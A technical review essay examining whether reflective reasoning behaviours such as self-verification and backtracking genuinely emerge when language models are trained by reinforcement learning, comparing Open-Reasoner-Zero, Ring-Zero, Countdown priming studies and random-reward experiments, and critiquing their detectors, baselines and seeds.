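One open project, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reported something resembling R1-Zero's sudden change. The team trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on a large collection of mathematics and reasoning problems. They used PPO, which relies on a second network to predict rewards, and rewarded only correct answers. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0 percent for DeepSeek's own zero-RL model from the same base, so the accuracy result replicates well.

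To study reflection, the team searched for five patterns: "wait,", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively,", and "however,". Around step 680, the reward, the average length of all answers, and the average length of correct answers containing one of the patterns all began to rise faster. The team read outputs from before and after this point and found the later ones more visibly reflective. They also describe "step moments" in the 7-billion-parameter model's test results, where accuracy and length suddenly rise together.

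None of the three curves shows how many answers contain reflection. The second and third can hardly move independently, since one is the average length of a subset of the answers in the other. Hu and colleagues also note that the reflective answers were always longer than average, and interpret this as extra thinking time. But any given word is more likely to appear in a longer answer. If "however," had a 5 percent chance of occurring in each 100 tokens, it would appear in about 10 percent of 200-token answers and 64 percent of 2,000-token answers, whether or not the model was reconsidering anything. The curves show that reward and length accelerated together. The claim about reflection rests on the team's reading of the outputs, and Hu and colleagues say that the episode needs further investigation.

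Training steps in Open-Reasoner-Zero and Logic-RL differ greatly in size, so Open-Reasoner-Zero's jump at step 680 can't be compared directly with Logic-RL's 1,800 steps without one. Open-Reasoner-Zero used 128 problems with 64 answers each, or 8,192 answers per step.

| Point in training | Answers per step | Answers so far |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-RL, step 1,800 (end of the word curves) | 64 | about 115,000 |
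| SimpleRL-Zoo, iteration 100 | 8,192 | about 820,000 |
| R1-Zero, step 8,000 ("wait" begins to spike) | 512 | about 4.1 million |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, step 680 | 8,192 | about 5.6 million |

Logic-RL's word curves end after about as many answers as Open-Reasoner-Zero processed in its first 14 steps. The number of answers only roughly measures how much training has changed a model, because learning rates and algorithms also differ. Still, the two projects that report a jump both trained on several million answers, so the absence of a jump in a short run is weak evidence about what happens in runs of that length.

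### Zero RL with a trillion parameters

The largest attempt so far is *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026), a collaboration that includes Renmin University of China and the company Ant Group. The team started from two base models of the Ling-2.5 family, with 104 billion and one trillion parameters. After its first stage of reinforcement learning, the larger model scored 89.1 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9 percent for R1-Zero. Only this first stage is zero RL. The team then fine-tuned the original base model on shortened answers from the trained model and applied two more stages of reinforcement learning.

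Tang and colleagues report that five behaviors emerged spontaneously in the trillion-parameter model: self-verification, parallel reasoning (trying several approaches within one answer), structured formatting, humanlike remarks such as "brain fart" or "nailed it", and "context anxiety", their name for breaking off a long derivation to guess. Their evidence consists of sample answers. They do not report how often each behavior occurred, how its frequency changed during training, or whether the base model already wrote such passages. They suspect that the humanlike remarks come from internet forums in the pretraining data.

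The samples are of mixed quality. In the self-verification sample, the model correctly computes the volume of liquid in a horizontal tank and confirms the result with a correct general formula. In the parallel reasoning sample, a father draws at random from ten red and ten white roses, and a bride steps toward a church for each red rose and away for each white one. The model first states that she must get ten steps ahead to enter, which would require ten red roses in the first ten draws, a probability of 1 in 184,756. It ends with 10/11, the correct probability that she is ever at least one step ahead. The printed excerpt omits the middle, so the model may have corrected its premise there, but the printed text does not show it checking one approach against another.

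In the sample for context anxiety, the model has to count the triangles in a 10-by-10 grid with one diagonal. It mentions the time it has invested, guesses 20, and supports the guess with a similar problem it claims to have found. The correct count is 110, because any horizontal line and any vertical line form a triangle with the diagonal unless all three meet at one point (11 × 11 − 11). The model does not mention a token limit, and giving up on a tedious count would explain the passage as well as awareness of a limit would.

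The comparison between the two model sizes is stronger evidence. The 104-billion-parameter model adopted structured formatting and self-verification only with a hand-designed reward, while the larger model did so without one. Tang and colleagues conclude that scale makes such rewards unnecessary. That may be true of their models, but size can't be the general condition, because Mistral-Small-24B learned to verify when Zeng's team trained it with a reward for correctness alone. Part of the difference must come from the pretraining data, the training recipe or how each team identified verification.

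#### Length inertia

Tang and colleagues also give the clearest warning against treating longer answers as a sign of more reasoning. The model's answers to easy questions that it got right at the first attempt kept getting longer as training went on, although there was nothing left to gain. In tests on the smaller model, doubling the maximum answer length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average answer length but raised the reward only marginally. They call this tendency "length inertia".

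They attribute the growth in answer length to the first stage's equal weighting of every token in a group of answers, which lets a long correct answer contribute more to the update than a short one. When they divided by answer length instead, length stayed flat. Liu and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen2.5-1.5B, where dividing by length made answers grow more. The two teams used different models and different algorithms, so we can't tell from these results which difference reversed the effect. A claim that a formula makes answers longer should therefore include the setting in which it was tested.

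Some of the added length was repeated checking. The team kept the shortest correct answer to each question from the base model's successor, had the model remove redundant parts, including repetitive verification steps, and then fine-tuned the base model on the results. The fine-tuned model scored 92.3 percent on AIME 2024, up from 89.1. The gain may come from selecting correct answers, so it does not prove that the checks did harm, but the model evidently did not need all of them.

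The project also shows that a replication can fail for technical reasons. In tests on the smaller model, training with a standard version of the algorithm collapsed within about 800 steps because of the mismatch between the sampling and training programs. A correction kept training stable. Without the correction, a team might have concluded that zero RL does not work on this base model.

### A negative result, and a reward for length

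Two teams independently found little growth on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zeng's group had first worked with this model in an early blog post, *SimpleRL-Reason*. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, copied its setup, with PPO and about 8,000 MATH problems, but wrote their own answer checker. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 52.0 to 77.4 percent. The base model already used the word "recheck", and it did not become more frequent. The words "retry" and "alternatively" did not increase appreciably either. Answers became shorter and then lengthened, but never exceeded the base model's length.

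Yeo and colleagues noticed that as response length recovered, the model's token probabilities moved back toward those of the base model. The responses may therefore have grown because the penalty for drifting from the base model pulled the model back toward its earlier behavior. They caution that reasoning behaviors can already be present in the base model and that reinforcement learning does not necessarily strengthen them.

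In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng and colleagues trained the same base model with PPO and GRPO. Accuracy improved under both, while the length of answers that ended normally stayed about the same. Such agreement between teams on one base model is rare in the zero RL literature, but it covers only length and accuracy, because only Yeo's team reports reflection for this model. Yeo's team measured reflection by keywords, which had missed the change in DeepSeek-Math-7B. The team also always had the model choose the most probable token, which yields one answer per problem, so a behavior that appears in one sampled answer in twenty could be missed.

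*RLSP*, a training method from early 2025, differs from the replications it is sometimes counted among because it adds an "exploration reward" that does not depend on correctness. In its simplest form, this rewards the model for writing more intermediate steps. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) used the method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and several Qwen2.5 models with PPO. With the exploration reward, all the models showed backtracking, verification or similar behavior in both mathematics and programming. With a reward for correctness alone, such behavior emerged only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and only in mathematics.

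One of their transcripts shows the problem with rewarding length. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is asked for the probability that a three-digit number ending in 0 is divisible by 4. It reaches the correct answer, 1/2, at step 7, then continues to step 23, confirming it in several ways. A model without the exploration reward answers 2/9, so the longer answer is better, but the confirmations did not contribute to that advantage. The reward does not explicitly target verification, but it encourages a model to recheck a finished solution by rewarding additional steps. The emergence of checking under this reward is therefore weak evidence that it would emerge under R1-Zero's. The starting models had also been instruction-tuned.

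### What agrees across teams

| Project | Starting model | Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Detector | Course of the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-RL, Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Logic puzzles | REINFORCE++ | One main run | Frequencies of single words; reading | Present by step 10, then a gradual rise in words |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Zeng and colleagues | Ten base models | Mathematics | GRPO | One main run per model | GPT-4o as judge | Rose on some models, stayed flat on others |
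| Open-Reasoner-Zero, Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 base models, four sizes | Mathematics and reasoning | PPO | One main run per size | Length of correct answers with one of five keywords; reading | Accelerated near step 680 |
| Ring-Zero, Tang and colleagues | Ling-2.5 base models, 104 billion and one trillion parameters | Mathematics | A variant of GRPO | One main run per size | Sample answers | Present after training; no curve |
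| Yeo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | PPO | One | Rates of five keywords | Did not rise |
| RLSP, Ye and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models | Mathematics and programming | PPO with a reward for length | Several models, two domains | Transcripts | Reported on all models; with correctness reward alone, on one |

Reflective behavior becomes more frequent on some base models, and this is the part of DeepSeek's claim that holds up across teams. The strongest evidence is the increase on Mistral-Small-24B, with smaller increases on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. But each increase comes from a single main run, and no second team has repeated any of them with the same base model and a comparable detector. Zero RL also doesn't always have this effect, since Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 improved without an increase in reflective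 behavior.

No replication has so far reproduced the sudden jump, so DeepSeek's single run is the only evidence for it. Open-Reasoner-Zero reports the closest result, an acceleration in reward and response length, whereas DeepSeek reported a surge in the word "wait". The runs without a jump don't refute DeepSeek's observation, because they were much shorter or have no published curve for the behaviors.

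Several apparent conflicts between studies can't be resolved because their detectors differ too much. Xie's team saw reflective words increase in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, while Zeng's team, using a judge, saw little change in another version of it. Longer answers, a different task or instruction tuning could each explain the difference. Zeng's team, again using the judge, found more verification in Llama-3.1-8B under a correctness reward, while Ye's team found no such behavior in the instruction-tuned version. Results may not be comparable even when studies look for the same words. Hu's team adopted essentially the five keywords that Yeo's team had used, but Yeo's team measured how often they occurred, while Hu's plotted the length of the correct answers that contained them.

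## Two base models trained on the Countdown number game

Zeng's team found that similar training made checking more common in some base models and left others unchanged. Gandhi and colleagues looked for the cause of such differences by altering base models before reinforcement learning and testing whether the training then worked better. They used two base models with about 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, and trained both on Countdown, the number game from Liu's pilot study.

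### The game and the two training runs

In one puzzle from the paper, the player must make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 using the four basic arithmetic operations. A solver might try 30 + 25 − 3 × 4, get 43 and note that this is too high, which is verification. Dropping that attempt and starting again is backtracking. The solver might then work backward from the target, which is called backward chaining. Since 32 is 8 × 4, the other three numbers have to make 8, which becomes a subgoal. They do so as 30 − 25 + 3, and the solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Answers are much easier to check than to find, so a model that keeps trying and checking has a larger advantage here than on most mathematics problems.

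Both models trained for 250 steps of PPO, with 256 puzzles per step and four answers per puzzle. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and proper formatting earned a bonus of 0.1. Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60 percent accuracy and Llama at about 30 percent.

The team used GPT-4o-mini to count how often each of the four behaviors occurred in the answers. Before training, Qwen showed all four substantially more often than Llama. Verification and backtracking then became more frequent in Qwen as its accuracy rose, while Llama showed little of any of the four behaviors throughout. Llama-3.1-70B, which the team examined but did not train, generally showed more of the behaviors than the much smaller Llama but still backtracked little.

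These counts are averages per answer, so Qwen's longer answers may explain part of the rise. The counts can also fall while the model is still checking its work. Early on, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until one fit, without commenting on the failures. A detector that relies on such remarks would record less verification, even though the model was still comparing each result with the target.

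The difference between the two runs suggests that the starting behaviors matter, but Qwen and Llama also differ in pretraining data and probably in arithmetic skill. The team therefore changed the behaviors and kept the model the same.

### Changing Llama before reinforcement learning

In the first intervention, the team fine-tuned the base models on a small set of examples, a step they call priming. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 1,200 puzzles with instructions to use only certain behaviors, and 1,000 of the solutions served as training examples. There were five such sets: one with backtracking alone, three that paired backtracking with one other behavior, and one with all four behaviors. After priming, the same reinforcement learning brought Llama to Qwen's level or above it. Llama's pretraining had not changed, so it did not prevent Llama from reaching that level. However, all five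 sets included backtracking, so the experiment does not show whether verification alone would have been enough.

Reinforcement learning did not preserve everything that priming had taught. In the model primed with all four behaviors, backtracking and verification became more frequent while backward chaining and subgoal setting declined. Yet each of the declining behaviors persisted in models that had learned it together with backtracking alone. Whether a behavior survives training therefore depends partly on what else the model can do. (In later work on the word "wait", reinforcement learning erased a marker that fine-tuning had introduced.)

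Claude's solutions might have helped because they contained correct answers. To test this, the team primed Llama only with solutions that showed the behaviors but ended in a wrong answer. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as when primed with correct ones. Correct answers were therefore not essential, but other content in the solutions may have mattered, since a failed attempt can still contain valid arithmetic with the right numbers.

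Two control sets tested whether any fine-tuning on Countdown, or just more room to write, would have the same effect. One had empty reasoning, and the other had placeholder tokens in place of reasoning, matched in length to the examples with all four behaviors. With either control, Llama reached only about 30 to 35 percent, close to its result without priming. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviors it had started with. A little fine-tuning can therefore remove a behavior as well as add one, much as Zeng's team saw with Mistral-Small-24B.

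The controls don't test whether arithmetic alone has an effect, because the placeholder text contains none. A closer control would use ordinary worked solutions that go straight to the answer.

The last intervention used pretraining text from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, instead of Countdown. A larger Qwen model sorted the documents into a set that showed the behaviors and a set that showed almost none, then rewrote every document as a question, a line of thought and an answer. The team continued Llama's pretraining separately on each set, using 8.3 million tokens in each case. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the version trained on the set with the behaviors performed about as well as Qwen, while the version trained on the other set improved only a little.

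This shows that the examples don't have to come from the game itself. The comparison also controls for the extra mathematics and for text written by a Qwen model. But the sets differed in their rewriting instructions as well as in selection. Only the instructions for the behavior-rich set explicitly asked for the behaviors, so some of the backtracking may have come from the rewriting model rather than the web pages.

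#### Seeds

Gandhi and colleagues do not state how many training seeds they used, and nothing in the paper indicates more than one run per condition. The number of conditions makes up for some of this. Eleven versions of Llama went through reinforcement learning. The seven that had received examples of the behaviors in some form did well, while the untouched model, the two priming controls and the pretraining control did poorly. If chance alone had decided which seven runs succeeded, they would be the same seven that had received examples one time in 330.

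That supports the effect of priming on Llama. The original contrast between Qwen and Llama has less support because it compares only one untouched model from each family. There is also no evidence that Qwen's change near step 30 would occur at the same point, or as abruptly, with another seed.

### How much backtracking helps

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, provide the missing control. They used a search program to write Countdown solutions with a set number of backtracks. In one example with a target of 124, the solution computes 47 − 27 = 20 and 20 × 10 = 200, subtracts the wrong number, then returns to 200 and subtracts 76. A solution with no backtracks contains only the correct steps. The researchers fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on solutions that all had the same number of backtracks, then applied reinforcement learning.

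| Backtracks per example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 | 35.2 |
| 1 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 48.2 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 | 29.3 |

*Countdown accuracy in percent after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, from Cai and colleagues.*

One backtrack gave the best result for all four models, 12 to 31 points above direct solutions. This is good evidence that backtracking itself matters. The results also support the idea that starting habits explain much of the difference between families, because the three older models, including Llama, finished within 1.3 points of each other when prepared with identical direct solutions.

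The result also limits the claim, because more backtracking was not better. Reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning took Qwen2.5-3B to 47.9 percent, about 15 points higher than with fine-tuning on examples with three backtracks. Accuracy with three backtracks was also less than half that with one. Length does not explain this difference, because Cai and colleagues list similar average lengths for one and three backtracks, at 796 and 745 tokens.

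The best number of backtracks also depends on the task. On Arc-1D, where the solver must infer a rule that transforms a row of colored cells, direct solutions were best for all three models tested. Qwen2.5-3B reached 90.1 percent with them, compared with 23.4 percent for reinforcement learning alone. Examples can therefore prepare a model very well without containing any backtracking. On Sudoku, the best results came from examples with five or ten backtracks, depending on the model. But Qwen2.5-3B's Sudoku scores are erratic. It scored 14.4 percent with no backtracks, 0 with one, 28.9 with five and 0 again with ten. Unstable training would explain this better than a real optimum at five, and the team reports no repeated seeds, so the exact optimum for Sudoku is doubtful. The Countdown optimum is more credible because it recurs in four models.

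Like Gandhi's team, Cai and colleagues found that wrong solutions were nearly as useful as right ones. They used the models' own earlier answers as examples, and the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.5 and 40.5 percent on Countdown. But when they took their best backtracking examples and paired each puzzle with the solution to a different one, training almost completely failed.

In one failed answer, one of these shuffled models writes "Wait, this doesn't lead to the correct solution", goes back a step, reports its new result as matching the problem, and submits an expression that does not correspond to its own calculation. A keyword count would record this as reflection, and a judge model might well label it as backtracking. So the presence of the behavior, which Gandhi's team considers the crucial factor, is not enough unless the behavior applies to the problem at hand.

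### Priming with other examples and on another task

Claude wrote the examples in Gandhi's priming sets, so Llama may have learned other things from that stronger model besides the four behaviors. Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SkillFactory*, avoided this problem by using only text from the model they were going to train. They had it attempt each problem many times and judge its own attempts, then kept the correct judgments and joined wrong and right attempts into a single answer that ended correctly. The study used Countdown, with two Qwen2.5 models and one from a third family, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Models fine-tuned on these answers were less accurate before reinforcement learning than models prepared in other ways, but more accurate on harder versions of the task afterwards, so a stronger teacher is evidently not required.

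In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) applied the idea to web search, where a model issues queries over several steps before answering. They looked for four different behaviors, such as checking a claim against several sources and recovering from a mistaken query. Priming gave a 37.2 percent relative improvement on three web benchmarks over reinforcement learning alone, and priming examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as those with right ones. Without priming, small Qwen and Llama models did not develop the behaviors during reinforcement learning.

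This repeats the wrong-solution result on a very different task, but length may contribute to the primed models' advantage. The priming examples averaged 6.8 steps, compared with 3.9 for examples the team chose only for their correct answers, so a model trained on the priming examples also learns to keep searching.

### Other Countdown runs with Qwen and Llama

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) later trained both families on Countdown without priming in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to a model's weights and moves toward the changes that score well. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) repeated part of that comparison. Both studies used instruction-tuned models, so neither is a strict replication of Gandhi's experiment.

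| Study and algorithm | Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy (%) | Llama-3.2 model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues, PPO | 3B base | about 60 | 3B base | about 30 |
| Qiu and colleagues, PPO | 3B instruct | 20.1 | 3B instruct | 35.3 |
| Qiu and colleagues, GRPO | 3B instruct | 30.9 to 32.5 | 3B instruct | 38.8 to 39.4 |
| Qiu and colleagues, GRPO | 1.5B instruct | 13.9 to 14.8 | 1B instruct | 13.0 to 14.5 |
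| *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, GRPO | 1.5B instruct | 56.4 | 1B instruct | 37.6 |

Qiu and colleagues write that their results confirm Gandhi's finding that reinforcement learning works unevenly across models. Their gains are uneven, but at 3 billion parameters the order is the reverse of Gandhi's. Llama started lower than Qwen, at 3.2 percent compared with 10.0, and finished higher. Instruction tuning may have given Llama reasoning behaviors that its base model lacked, which would fit Gandhi's explanation, but Qiu and colleagues did not measure those behaviors.

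Training settings may also explain part of the original gap between Qwen and Llama. Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings for each model separately, because reinforcement learning made little progress unless the learning rate and the penalty for drift were just right. Gandhi's team gave both models the same settings, which may have suited Qwen better. But that wouldn't explain why primed Llama succeeded with those settings.

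The last two rows differ even more. Two teams applied GRPO to the same Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and one reached about 14 percent accuracy while the other reached 56 percent. This 42-point difference must come from the puzzles, the recipe or chance, and it is larger than the gap between Qwen and Llama that Gandhi's team set out to explain. A single accuracy figure on Countdown is therefore weak evidence of what a base model can learn.

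### When training fails on a new base model

A team trying to reproduce emergent backtracking on Llama-3.2-3B with Gandhi's recipe would have reported a failure, though priming the model with a thousand examples would have reversed that result. A failed replication on a new base model may therefore mean that the model lacked something the recipe needs, rather than that the original result was a fluke. This explanation has to be tested, because otherwise it could excuse any failure. Researchers can count the reasoning behaviors in the base model before training, then prime it and repeat the same training. If the primed model also fails, a lack of those behaviors was probably not the only problem.

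Success on Qwen is not evidence that other model families will respond the same way, and Qwen models also react differently from other families to random rewards. Some accounts nonetheless treat the two-model comparison as a general rule. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, that base models with the four behaviors can use reinforcement learning effectively, while models without them struggle to benefit. Gandhi's experiments support this for small models on Countdown, where retrying is most of the task. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is an exception in Zeng's study, where it improved on ordinary mathematics without the four behaviors.

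## Training with random and wrong rewards

A behavior may become more common during reinforcement learning because it helps the model earn the reward. One way to test this is to keep everything else about the training the same but give rewards unrelated to whether an answer is right. If the behavior still becomes more common, rewarding correct answers was not necessary for the increase. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Spurious Rewards* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model on which Yeo's team had found no increase in reflection.

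### Five rewards for one model

The team trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 answers per problem. Each run used a different rule to decide whether an answer received a reward of 1 or 0. The main test was MATH-500, the standard set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4 percent on it before this training.

| Reward | Answers that earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Answers with code after 150 steps |
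|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those matching the known result | 29.1 | 47% |
| Majority vote | Those matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 | 72% |
| Format only | Those with anything in the box for the final answer | 13.8 | 93% |
| Wrong answers | Those matching a majority answer that was wrong | 24.1 | 86% |
| Random | Half of all answers, by chance | 21.4 | 82% |

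*Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from Shao and colleagues. The gains are after 300 steps. Before training, 65 percent of answers contained code.*

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. To earn the reward for wrong answers, the model had to produce a readable answer that it was already fairly likely to give. The team suspects that many of these answers were close to the right ones, so that largely sound reasoning earned the reward. The random reward is a better control because it does not depend on the answer.

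The gains shrank on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models came out, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each contest has only 30 questions, so the team warns against reading much into differences of less than about two points.

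Shao and colleagues also trained eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. OLMo 2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with correct rewards, and Llama models gained little or got worse when the reward was random or wrong. The large gain from random rewards is therefore mainly limited to the Qwen2.5-Math models.

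### Reasoning written as code

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its MATH-500 answers, although it had no way to run any. It wrote the program and then predicted the output. For the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it gave the output as 10.816653826391969, correct to 14 decimal places, and then answered 3√13. Shao and colleagues call this "code reasoning" and suspect that the model had seen many such solutions in pretraining. Its answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time and those without code 28.0 percent. (One table in the paper lists 35.0 percent for the latter, but only 28.0 fits the overall score of 49.4.)

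With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose gradually to as much as 95.6 percent. With the other rewards, including correct ones, it reached about 90 percent within the first 15 steps. In the run with correct rewards, the share later fell below its starting level as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. This decline did not occur with random rewards. The increase therefore did not require correct rewards, but anyone who saw only the first 15 steps of the run with correct rewards could have concluded that rewarding correctness had taught the model to reason in code.

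To test whether code raised accuracy, the team made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python," which raised its accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. In another test, the team withheld the reward from any answer containing the word "python". The format reward then stopped helping, but the reward for wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500, so code reasoning explains only part of the gains. Avoiding repetition may explain some of the rest, since a reward for answers that did not repeat any string more than ten times also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models.

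The same training can also make code rarer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92 percent of its answers. It was right 39.9 percent of the time with code and 61.5 percent without. Rewarding correct answers, majority-vote answers or even wrong answers reduced its use of code. Whether training increased or decreased code use depended on how useful code already was to the base model.

### How clipping could favor common behaviors

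It is unclear why random rewards would change a model systematically. If the model usually answers correctly, both the rewarded and the penalized answers will be mostly correct. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so when rewards are random, every answer has an expected advantage of zero and the updates to each token should cancel out over time.

Shao and colleagues attribute the exception to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much an update can change the model. Their software sampled 1,024 answers and then updated the model eight times, using 128 answers each time. After the first update, the model assigned tokens slightly different probabilities than it had when it generated them. Let R be a token's new probability divided by its old one. The experiments used a clipping limit of 0.2.

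1. While R is between 0.8 and 1.2, positive and negative advantages both affect the token, and on average they cancel.
2. When R exceeds 1.2, clipping removes the effect of positive advantages. Only negative ones remain, and they push the probability down.
3. When R falls below 0.8, clipping removes the effect of negative advantages, and the remaining positive ones push the probability up.

If μ is the probability of a positive advantage times its average size, the expected push on the token is

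- +μ∇R if R < 0.8
- 0 if 0.8 ≤ R ≤ 1.2
- −μ∇R if R > 1.2

where ∇R is the change to the weights that increases R. This looks symmetrical, but a probability can't exceed 1. A token with an old probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before the downward push began, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it up. A token with an old probability of 0.02 meets the downward push at 0.024. Over many updates, common tokens can therefore gain probability while rare ones have little room to grow. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the tokens that begin a Python solution are common, and Python solutions tend to be right.

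The team tested this by removing clipping in three ways. One was to delete it from the code. The other two changed the batch sizes so that the model was updated only once per round of sampling, which keeps R at 1, so clipping never takes effect. Random rewards raised accuracy consistently across several training seeds with clipping, but produced no meaningful improvement on average without it. In a comparison of runs with and without clipping, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose only when clipping was used.

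This is good evidence that clipping matters, but the test had two weaknesses. The runs with changed batch sizes were stable, but they had an eighth as many updates, which might be why they didn't improve. The runs with clipping deleted kept all eight updates, but their results varied greatly between seeds, and some reached high accuracy by chance. A team that had trained only one of those seeds could have reported a large gain from a reward that contained no information, even without clipping.

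Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found support for the same idea in a much simpler experiment, a choice between two actions with equal average rewards. REINFORCE, an older algorithm, behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted toward whichever action the starting model was already more likely to choose.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree with this account that clipping makes the model's output less varied, but they argue that less variety alone does not improve accuracy. They derive an upper bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to be a useful learning signal. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, contrary to Shao's results for Llama. Their experiments include distilled models, which were trained on the output of other models, so the Llama models in the two studies may have behaved differently before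 this training.

The two teams disagree mainly about accuracy. Both find that clipping concentrates the model on what it already tends to write, which is enough to make a common behavior more common whether or not it helps. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in their June 2025 abstract, but their February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

### Test problems in the pretraining data

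In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiment with the same setup. Random rewards again raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, but they barely changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score or even lowered it. The gain on the Qwen model therefore reproduces across teams, but Wu and colleagues suspected that this model had memorized the test.

Given only the first 60 percent of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems word for word and answered 53.6 percent correctly. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8 percent and answered 2.4 percent correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer collection released in May 2025, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2 percent correctly. This difference is hard to explain unless Qwen's pretraining data contained many of the MATH-500 problems.

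Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and powers, that no model could have seen. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, it improved steadily only with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gains, and rewarding every incorrect answer quickly damaged the model's arithmetic. They conclude that random rewards only help the model retrieve memorized answers.

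The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Besides being new, the problems differ from those in MATH-500 because they require long calculations but no choice of method. If random rewards help by making a model choose its better method more often, they might not help on pure calculation, even without memorization. Memorized answers alone also don't explain why Python became more common, although the memorized solutions may have been written in Python.

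*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the network and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall during training with uninformative rewards. For its tests, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But a model can also start answering correctly because it formats its answer properly or switches to code, so this selection assumes part of what the study is meant to show.

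### Starting scores that were too low

A gain also depends on the score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the starting model's reported accuracy was well below Qwen's official figures or the results of standardized evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than a properly tested starting model. Better prompts, recommended sampling settings and more careful answer extraction could have produced the same improvement without training.

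Shao's measurements support this criticism. The untrained model scored 49.4 percent with Qwen's default prompt, 63.2 with the prompt from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, and 68.8 with a passage of meaningless Latin placeholder text. Training with random rewards under the default prompt brought it to 70.8, only two points above the score with the placeholder text. Training with correct rewards brought it to 78.5, still almost ten points above the best untrained score. The placeholder text was a lucky choice, since the team found that other random passages did not always help. Formatting explains little of its advantage over the default prompt, because the share of answers with a readable result rose by only about five points, while accuracy rose by more than 19.

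The low baseline greatly weakens the claim that random rewards improve mathematical ability. It matters less for the increase in code, which the team measured under the same prompt before and after training.

The dispute remains open as of October 2026. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, lists clipping, contamination and the model's general strength as competing explanations. It also notes that the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, relate such conflicting results to how well a model's existing abilities match the task. More than one of these explanations may be true of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

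### What a random-reward control can rule out

Suppose a model checks its work twice as often after training with correct rewards. If the same happens with random rewards, the increase is no evidence that rewarding correct answers taught the model to check its work. Correct rewards may still have changed something that the frequency of checking doesn't measure, such as how often a check finds a real error.

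If self-verification increases only with correct rewards, information about correctness contributed to the increase. That does not prove that self-verification helped the model answer correctly, since training reinforces everything in a rewarded answer. A random-reward control also can't separate the effect of correctness from that of formatting when the reward covers both, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Researchers need a run that rewards format alone to separate them.

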